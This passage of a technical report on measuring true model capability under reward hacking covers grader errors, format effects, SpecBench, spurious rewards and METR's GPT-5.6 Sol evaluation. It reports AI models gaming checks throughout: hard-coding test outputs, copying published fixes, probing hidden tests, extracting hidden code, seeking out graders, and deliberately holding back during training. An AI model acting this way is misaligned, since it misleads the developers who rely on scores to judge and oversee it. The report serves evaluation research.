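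The correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise quickly and then level off often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs. With the weak judge, both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end.

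This is consistent with the proof that a training record can't guarantee that hacks will be detected, because Mahmoud and colleagues knew that $\Delta$ worked on their tasks only from the panel's verdicts, which are not part of that record. If the panel had been wrong and the weak judge right, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have ended training while the model was still improving.

The evidence comes from two subjects and one family of models, with a single run of each configuration. A developer who wants to use $\Delta$ on a new task should first compare it with trusted verdicts on that task, and repeat the comparison from time to time. $\Delta$ also measures progress only towards what the model would write if it could see the criteria. It kept improving to the end of training even when the strong judge rewarded longer and less accurate medical answers.

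## Finding skill gains the reward does not show

Auditing accepted attempts shows how much of the reward came from real solutions, but it can't reveal skill that earned no reward. Such skill matters most when the reward curve is flat, because a developer may then stop a run that was working or wrongly conclude that the model has not gained a dangerous ability.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

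The identity $c = R(1-q)$ leaves out correct attempts that the grader rejects. If a share $m$ of the rejected attempts is correct, the true success rate is

$$c = R(1-q) + (1-R)\,m$$

Suppose the reward stays at 0.40 between two checkpoints and the model never hacks, but $m$ rises from 10% to 30%. The success rate then rises from 0.46 to 0.58. The developer has to audit rejected attempts at both checkpoints to detect this gain.

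Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited Prime Verifier, a widely used answer matcher. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems, four times each. They then asked two language models to compare 226,000 answers that the matcher had rejected, all given in the required box, with the stored answers. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The true figure may be higher, because they counted an answer only if both models accepted it. The matcher most often rejected correct answers because either answer contained ordinary words, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

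They also regraded the attempts that two 7-billion-parameter models made during reinforcement learning. On average, the matcher had rejected about 20% of all attempts even though they were correct. Early in training, the matcher found no correct attempt for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% on regrading. So for 15% of the questions, the model sometimes solved the problem but received no reward. An ordinary training set might have fewer wrongly rejected attempts, because the researchers had picked questions with low recorded pass rates, which favours questions that the matcher grades badly.

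Xu and colleagues measured how much skill the reward missed, but not whether that amount grew. The share of questions with at least one wrongly rejected attempt rose to about half by the end of training, but this share is cumulative, so it can't fall. Concluding that false rejections hid growth in skill therefore requires a small inference beyond what they measured.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% when researchers added a small judge to recheck rejected answers. Most of the improvement was on a benchmark of hard-to-grade answers that the researchers had built themselves. As Gupta and Joshi point out, nobody has reported how often this judge accepts wrong answers. Huang and colleagues saw a model learn to exploit a judge in the same role, so using one only for measurement is safer.

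#### Testing the matcher without a model

A developer can find many false rejections before training starts. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a new line. Any rejection must then be an error, so nobody has to label the answers. Xin tested four configurations of common matchers on the kinds of rewrite that each is supposed to handle.

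| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Three-stage matcher (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% |
| Text normaliser from DeepSeekMath's line of tools | 95.2% |

The first two are settings of the same program, yet they disagreed on about half of the answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the default setting. The three-stage matcher returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and judged all the others correctly, so a developer should log crashes separately from rejections. It also wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%.

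These percentages don't measure how often each matcher rejects a real model's correct answers, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. The failures in Xin's test mainly involved punctuation, while those that Xu and colleagues found in real answers mainly involved words. Xin's test takes little effort and finds faults to fix, but measuring $m$ requires an audit of the model's own attempts.

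Such an audit needn't be large. If $m$ is near 40%, a random sample of 200 rejected attempts estimates it to within about seven percentage points. With a reward of 0.40, the success rate is then uncertain by about four points. It is best to draw the attempts from different questions, since Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a matcher's errors tend to recur across attempts at the same question. The sample should also include responses with no boxed answer, which Xu and colleagues left out.

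### Learning the format instead of the task

The reward can also rise because the model learns the expected answer format, without any gain in skill. A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how much the score can depend on how a grader extracts the answer. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 100 problems, using a prompt that asked for the final answer between two tags. A strict extractor read only the number between the tags, another took the last number in the response, and a lenient one accepted any response that contained the right number.

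In the run that used the strict extractor as the reward, the model's score rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of responses with tagged answers rose from 42% to 89%. If the tagged answers had stayed as accurate as they were at the start, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 21%. When the last number in each response was graded instead, the trained model scored 28.2% and the untrained model scored 26.5%.

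A second run used the lenient extractor as the reward, and here the format hid a gain instead.

| Second run | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right number anywhere in the response | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| Right number comes last | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| Response uses the tags | 39.0% | 6.2% |

The model improved on the first two measures but almost stopped using the tags. The strict extractor finds no answer without them, so it would have made the run look like a failure, scoring the trained model at 6.2% at most, below the roughly 10% an untrained model gets.

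The experiment used a single random seed and small tests, so it shows only that the choice of extractor can reverse the conclusion. Gupta and Joshi report that, in larger models too, answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, by up to 10 percentage points.

To separate format from skill, the developer can rescore saved attempts from both checkpoints with a method that ignores format, such as a model judge that only has to find the final answer. In the GSM8K experiment, such a judge agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50 responses. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a comparison run that rewards only the format. If that run produces much of the same improvement on a test, the improvement is weak evidence of better mathematics.

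### When hacks have pushed the reward to its ceiling

A model that already earns nearly full reward can't earn much more, whatever it learns. Suppose the reward is 0.99 out of 1 and 90% of it comes from hacks. The true success rate is then about 10%. If it rose to 50%, the reward could increase by at most 0.01.

Khalifa and colleagues produced rewards of this kind in a variant of their number puzzle. During training, the prompt told the model that it could overwrite the test function, and two Qwen models did so in nearly 100% of their attempts. When the researchers removed this hint from the prompt at test time, the models almost never cheated. The loophole had kept their training reward close to its maximum, so the reward carried almost no information about how well they could solve the puzzle.

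The ceiling can also apply to only part of the training set. Suppose the model hacks 60% of the tasks every time for full reward and works honestly on the other 40%, where its success rate rises from 20% to 50%. The overall reward rises from 0.68 to 0.80. If the new skill would have helped as much on the hacked tasks, the model's honest ability has grown by 30 points, but the reward has grown by only 12. Plotting the reward separately for each group of tasks would reveal the larger gain.

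It is less clear that skill often keeps growing once every attempt earns the maximum reward. A task on which every attempt earns full marks teaches the model nothing, so any new skill would have to come from other tasks, or from the model continuing to solve problems while it also tampers with the tests. Researchers have measured rewards reaching the maximum, but the idea that learning continues afterward is so far based only on reasoning.

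Rescoring the saved attempts with a stricter grader isn't enough to show whether the model's skill improved between checkpoints. If the model hacked every attempt, the stricter grader will reject nearly all of them at both checkpoints, and the developer will learn only that the model cheated.

### Rerunning hacked tasks with the loophole closed

A developer has to give a model the tasks it hacks again without the loophole to see what it can do honestly on them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes such a rerun at Cursor, which makes coding software. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs have published fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks with access to the web and the project's history. A language model then read the attempts and judged that Opus had retrieved the published fix in 63% of the successes.

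Discounting those successes leaves about 32% of all tasks, which understates Opus's real ability. Opus solved 73.0% when Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access.

Opus could solve at least half of the copied tasks by itself. In the open run, it copied the fix for about 55% of all tasks, solved 32% honestly and failed 13%. Even if it solved every task in the last two groups during the sealed run, they would account for only 45 of the 73 points it scored there. The other 28 points must come from tasks where it had copied the fix, and they make up just over half of those tasks. If it again solved the 32% and failed the 13%, the share is about three quarters.

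This calculation assumes that the language model classified the attempts correctly. It also comes from an evaluation of a finished model, so we can only infer that the same effect occurs during training. Measuring a gain requires rerunning both the earlier and the later model. Cursor did this for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The later model scored 14.8 points higher in the open environment but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so the open test exaggerated a real gain.

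Models sometimes hack tasks they could not have solved. *Coding or Cheating?* examined attempts by recent coding models at 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. The models typically tried to solve a task honestly first and searched for the published fix when they got stuck. They rarely searched for it on easy problems. If a model cheats only as a last resort, it hacks the tasks it is least likely to solve.

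Training on a loophole can also leave a model without an honest method for a rerun to reveal. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems with a hint in the prompt until it earned more reward than a model trained without hints. Qwen2.5-3B had learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint. Such a failure doesn't prove that the skill is absent, because the model may be persisting with a habit that no longer works. A rerun's result is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's skill.

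The developer also has to check that the loophole is closed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes two tests of a repair. The weaker test replays the recorded exploit and confirms that it now fails. The stronger test has models attempt the task afresh and looks for any other way to the answer. In one case, fresh attempts exposed an extra copy of the protected material, which one attempt in seven had read. A repair can also accidentally make a task impossible, so a known correct solution should still pass, and ideally a model should still be able to find one. After one repair, each model made three fresh attempts, and only one attempt, by Claude Fable 5, succeeded. These cautions come from only three tasks, but following them takes little effort.

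Reward can also fail to show a model's skill when there is no loophole. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models can hold back during reinforcement learning if deliberately trained to, but they found no spontaneous tendency to do this in the frontier models they audited.

### Training on ever harder tasks

Developers often make tasks harder as the model improves, which can hold the reward steady by design. The training method in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) raises the next round's difficulty by one step if the average reward in a round exceeds an upper threshold, and lowers it by one step if the average drops below a lower threshold. The reward will therefore tend to stay between or near the thresholds however much the model improves. The difficulty setting is then a better measure of progress than the reward,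 although reward hacking could raise it too.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. The grader makes no mistakes, and the model improves at every difficulty level while the developer shifts training towards harder tasks.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the start | 80% | 40% | 10% | |
| Share of tasks at the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.61 |
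| Success rate later | 90% | 70% | 40% | |
| Share of tasks later | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.57 |

The reward falls from 0.61 to 0.57. The later model would score 0.79 on the original mix of tasks, so its improvement raises the reward by 0.18 and the harder mix lowers it by 0.22.

Real training runs show the same pattern. In *VERIFY-RL* (2026), the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.60 to 0.88 over ten passes through the data, but dipped from 0.76 to 0.74 when harder problems entered the training. The paper attributes the dip to disruption from exploring new problems, but a harder mix would lower the average even without any disruption, and accuracy on the easiest problems fell by only one point. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run that kept replacing mastered questions with harder ones while the model's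 performance improved steadily. This is the most certain of the ways the reward can miss a gain, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

Filtering can distort the average in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a method that drops every group of attempts whose scores are all the same. If the training log averages only the remaining groups, a task disappears from the average once the model masters it. This lowers the average, while dropping tasks the model never solves raises it.

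Researchers can find skill gains that the reward does not show by choosing a fixed set of tasks before training and running every checkpoint on all of them, with the same grader and number of attempts. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), researchers set aside 1,495 problems, a fifth of their training set, with the same spread of difficulty as the whole. The model attempted each problem 32 times at every checkpoint. This is more reliable than reusing scores from the training log, which has no recent attempts at tasks that training has dropped. The set also needs problems well beyond the starting model's ability, or scores will reach a ceiling and later gains will not show.

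Those 1,495 problems came from the training set, so the model could have improved on them partly by memorising their answers. *RLVE* (2025), which also adapts its training tasks to the model, avoided this by generating 4,000 separate problems only for testing, spread evenly over a fixed range of difficulty.

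## Measuring capability independently of the reward

Running every checkpoint on the same fixed tasks makes the scores comparable, but they can still mislead in the same way as the reward if the test shares a flaw with training. A held-out measurement therefore has to meet several requirements.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model has not trained on the tasks | It repeats answers it has memorised |
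| The grader differs from the training grader | Answers that exploit the training grader also score well on the test |
| The environment has none of the loopholes in training | The model takes the shortcut, and the score says little about its skill |
| The developer doesn't use the results to choose or tune the model | The developer keeps whichever checkpoint happened to do well on this test |
| The tasks are newer than all the model's training data | The model saw the tasks and their solutions before reinforcement learning began |

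### Why new tasks are not enough

A hack can carry over to new tasks as easily as a skill can, and the grader used in training will reward both. For example, the models Yoon and colleagues trained met more of the formal requirements on new prompts while their responses got worse.

A different grader doesn't help if it misses the same errors. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes the GCC torture suite, a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the compiler on 299 tests, about half of them from the torture suite, and it passed 83.3%. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so more tests of that kind would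 not have exposed the problem.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the score even if nobody cheats. Suppose 20 checkpoints can each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and the developer tests each on 300. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 55% on average. When checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, their errors are partly correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller. The developer can easily avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

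### SpecBench

SpecBench, released in May 2026, measures how far a score on visible tests overstates the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent (a language model that can edit and run code) receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets.

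If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Zhao and colleagues collected about 2,000 runs in which agents repeatedly revised their programs to pass more of the visible tests. Every model got close to full marks on these tests, so the visible scores hardly distinguished strong models from weak ones. The hidden scores varied widely and were lower for weaker models. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested.

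The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile (the gap that only one run in ten exceeds), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21), so it predicts the gap on any particular task poorly. Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

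One of the widest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from special-casing. OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each program in the table, and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search method discarded it because the table had a higher visible score.

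Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", but much of it comes from agents failing at a difficult task without cheating. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't prove that a program works. The hidden score is the better measure of capability, and the gap shows how misleading the visible score was.

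Adding combined tests to the visible set narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The SQL database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.

In SpecBench, the agents revised programs without reinforcement learning or any other change to the models themselves. SpecBench shows what can happen when an agent works towards a test score, but the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to training.

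In an earlier study, the same group had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself, while the researchers also measured how fast a complete model trained with it. In 73.8% of cases, the program became faster in isolation but the training did not. A hidden test like this checks whether the work achieves its purpose, which more timings of the isolated program could not do.

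### Random rewards and higher test scores

A model's score on problems outside its training set can rise by more than 20 points even when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including one that rewarded each answer with 50% probability regardless of its content. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 2024 AIME.

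| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Answers matching a known wrong one | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model, training with rewards based on something other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The gains also mostly failed to carry over to other models. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards generally stayed flat or got worse.

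#### Clipping

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far an update can move each token's probability. In these runs, an update stopped reinforcing a token once its probability had risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore holds back unlikely text more than likely text, so even random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do.

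Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code in its working, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and these were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to about 95%. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains from random rewards were no longer reliable, though some runs improved by chance. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they say that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

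#### Contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination, meaning that the model had already seen MATH-500. To test this, they gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |
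| LiveMathBench (newer): completes the problem word for word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (newer): gives the right answer anyway | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model that can complete half of the problems word for word has very likely seen them before. On this explanation, random rewards make the model more likely to retrieve memorised answers.

The researchers also generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Correct rewards produced steady progress, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. They take this as proof that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems also have long decimal answers that the model almost never gets exactly right, so random rewards might have failed because the problems were too hard.

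#### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards help models that already solve most of the problems. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, too few to provide a useful signal. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, contrary to what Shao and colleagues had found.

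R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a strong Llama model, also gained from random rewards. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. Neither the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nor the 7B model, when trained on harder competition problems, made a comparable gain.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains. But they also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher model for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so this comparison can't rule contamination out. In their mathematical model, random rewards remove, on average, all the learning signal that correct grading would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less to learn, which helps explain why its training is more stable but not why it improves.

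#### What the dispute means for held-out tests

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, and the explanations are compatible. A model that has memorised a benchmark will also be strong on it, and clipping could reinforce memorised answers as well as useful habits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. Researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. Its accuracy on a held-out test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The strings contained no mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, which the instruction also specified.

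On any of these accounts, the model already had whatever raised its score. If a developer sees a 29-point gain after training on correct rewards, and random rewards produce 21 of those points, the information in the reward may account for only about eight. The developer can check this directly with a control run that uses random rewards. Another control run that rewards only the format can separate out the part of the gain that comes from formatting.

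A developer can check for contamination by having the model complete truncated problem statements, as Wu and colleagues did. If the model often reproduces the missing text, that is strong evidence of contamination, but a low rate doesn't rule it out, because a model may remember a solution without remembering the exact wording of the question. Newer tasks are less likely to be contaminated, but there may be few of them. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 percentage points is little more than one problem. Generated tasks are new and plentiful, but they tend to cover narrow skills such as arithmetic.

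### Giving the model a fair chance

A low score can come from a poor test setup instead of low ability. If the setup holds back the earlier checkpoint more than the later one, it exaggerates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its score in official or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was also below that properly measured starting score. Likely causes included unsuitable prompts, answers that the grader failed to extract, and limits on response length.

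Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training is especially sensitive to the prompt. Shao and colleagues raised it from 49.4% to 64.4% on MATH-500, with no training, by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much worse with the official chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking, and that much of its apparent gain from training came from adapting to the template.

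The best prompt also varies between models. The sentence about Python lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. It is therefore best to compare two checkpoints twice, once under identical conditions and once with the best prompt found for each. If the gain appears only under identical conditions, training may only have taught the model to cope with that prompt.

The model also needs the tools and time that the task normally allows. Blocking internet access removes one way to find published solutions, but it may also remove documentation that a programmer would usually consult. The developer can provide a saved copy of the documentation instead.

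Measured capability also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Researchers call this probability pass@16, and the success rate on a single attempt pass@1. If someone can recognise a working answer, as with a software exploit, pass@16 may be a better measure of the danger than pass@1.

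Comparing pass@1 after training with pass@16 before it can also help distinguish new skill from greater consistency. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic with correct rewards, its ordinary score rose above the starting model's best score in 16 attempts, which never happened with random rewards. The result is fairly good evidence that the correct rewards did more than make existing successes more frequent, though 16 attempts don't show everything a model can do.

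### How many tasks and audits are enough

If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50% on 300 tasks, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. Running each task several times helps less than it seems, because it only averages out variation between attempts at the same task. Eight attempts per task reduce the margin to 2.0 points if the model has a 50% chance of solving every task, but don't reduce it at all if the model always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half.

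#### Comparing checkpoints on the same tasks

The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the sampling error of both. Suppose one checkpoint solves 150 of 300 tasks and a later one solves 165, a gain of five percentage points. If each checkpoint were tested on a different set of tasks, the margin of error on that gain would be 8.0 points, so the later checkpoint might be no better.

A paired comparison runs both on the same tasks and counts only those where the result changed. If the later checkpoint solves $g$ tasks that the earlier one failed, and fails $l$ that the earlier one solved, the gain is $(g-l)/n$ and its standard error is

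$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

With 25 tasks gained and 10 lost, the gain is still five points but the margin of error is only 3.8, so the improvement is probably real. With 70 gained and 55 lost, the margin of error would be 7.3 points. Pairing therefore helps mainly when the checkpoints agree on most tasks.

Results on individual tasks can also reveal losses that don't show up in the average. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on their own majority answers stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, even though pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

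Scores on some tests vary more than on others between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), scores across the late checkpoints of one run had an average standard deviation of 2.69 points on multiple-choice mathematics tests and 0.92 on open-answer tests. With four choices, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing. Open-answer tests are therefore preferable where a grader can handle them. Averaging scores over several late checkpoints is also more reliable than using the last one alone.

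#### Auditing accepted answers

A developer can estimate how much of the reward comes from correct work by auditing accepted answers. Suppose the reward is 0.80 and the developer finds 64 wrong answers in a random sample of 200 accepted ones. The hacked share of accepted answers is then about 32%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 39%. Correct work therefore contributes about 0.80 × 0.68 = 0.54 to the reward, or between 0.49 and 0.59 given the interval. The true success rate may be higher, because this estimate leaves out any correct answers that the grader rejected.

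An audit of this size can show that the reward is badly inflated, but it can easily miss a small change in skill. Suppose an earlier checkpoint had a reward of 0.70 and a hacked share of 25% in its own audit of 200. Correct work accounted for 0.525 of that 0.70, so the apparent gain since then is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven.

Even if all 200 answers are correct, the hacked share could still be as high as 1.5% at the same level of confidence. These intervals also assume that the auditors are right, which is more likely if they don't know which checkpoint produced an answer.

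### What to report

Gupta and Joshi recommend a list of things to publish with every training result.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its version and settings, how it extracts answers, and separately, the grader used for evaluation |
| Grader errors | False acceptances and false rejections on the model's own attempts, at the start and end of training; results of attacks on any model judge; how often the grader returned no valid verdict |
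| Training | The score from a trusted grader alongside the reward; both the final and the best checkpoint; pass@1 and pass@k; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; control runs with random and format rewards; tests newer than the model and a check for contamination; results for individual problems and categories |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with the truth |
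| Data | Audits of the reference answers; examples from other models filtered by true correctness; the graders' verdicts and the code |

The evaluation grader has its own entry because papers using different graders have reported different scores for the same method. Reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one shows how much of a result might come from choosing a lucky checkpoint. The advice to use several model families is there because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used Qwen, and some of their results may depend on behaviors or memorized data that other models lack.

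### What independent measurement costs

Expert time is often the largest expense. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, auditing 200 answers takes about 33 hours, and repeating the audit at ten checkpoints takes about two months of full-time work. Specialists in medicine or computer security may need much longer for each answer. A panel of three strong model judges is cheaper than experts, but the judges can share the same mistakes.

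Realistic tests are also slow. A SpecBench run typically took two to four hours, and Zhao and colleagues put the total cost of model use at $38,904, although the costs they list for each agent add up to about $33,500. A large developer could afford to test a few checkpoints this way, but not every step of training. Cheaper tests with short answers can cover more checkpoints, but they leave out the long tasks where the gaps were largest.

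Good tasks also become less useful over time. Once a task and its solution are public, they may end up in the next model's training data, as seems to have happened with MATH-500. A private test stays useful longer, but outsiders can't check it for errors. It also gradually becomes less independent of training if the developer keeps changing the training in response to its results. A developer can slow this by reserving some tasks for a few important decisions and writing replacements before the reserve runs out.

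## Scoring a held-out test when the model cheats on it

New private tasks stop a model from repeating memorised answers, but not from looking for flaws in the tasks. Models can carry this habit over from training. In one case, models that had learned to tamper with a number puzzle went on to special-case ordinary Python problems.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a related change in a much larger model, the reasoning model o3. During part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, o3 wrote more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring its work, both in tests of its behaviour and in hard engineering tasks. It also began searching its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. Thinking about a grader isn't cheating, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments. But a model that looks for the grader in a new test is more likely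 to find any flaws the test has.

Cheating can also carry over from one task to the next without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with AI agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. The agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record. It is therefore safer to start each held-out task afresh, without notes or messages from earlier ones.

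### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got estimates ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

The unit is hours because METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which number more than a hundred, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

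$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. This horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

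| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which rules out the second and third estimates and much of the interval around the first. Discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

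The estimates are so far apart partly because a change in the success rate on long tasks produces a proportionally much larger change in the horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours has a 41% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and a model with a horizon 24 times as long, 270 hours, has a 94% chance.

METR instead based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working test would have provided, because the scores came from the developer and extrapolating a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the report before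 publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.4 caused this problem before GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR added GPT-5.4 to its published list in April 2026. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith gives the model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure, and 13 hours if it doesn't.

### What each scoring rule assumes

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. The developer wants to know how many it could solve honestly, which depends on how many of the 20 it would have solved without cheating.

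| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Score | Honest successes this assumes among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50/100 = 50% | 0 |
| Discard | 50/80 = 62.5% | 12.5 |
| Count as successes | 70/100 = 70% | 20 |

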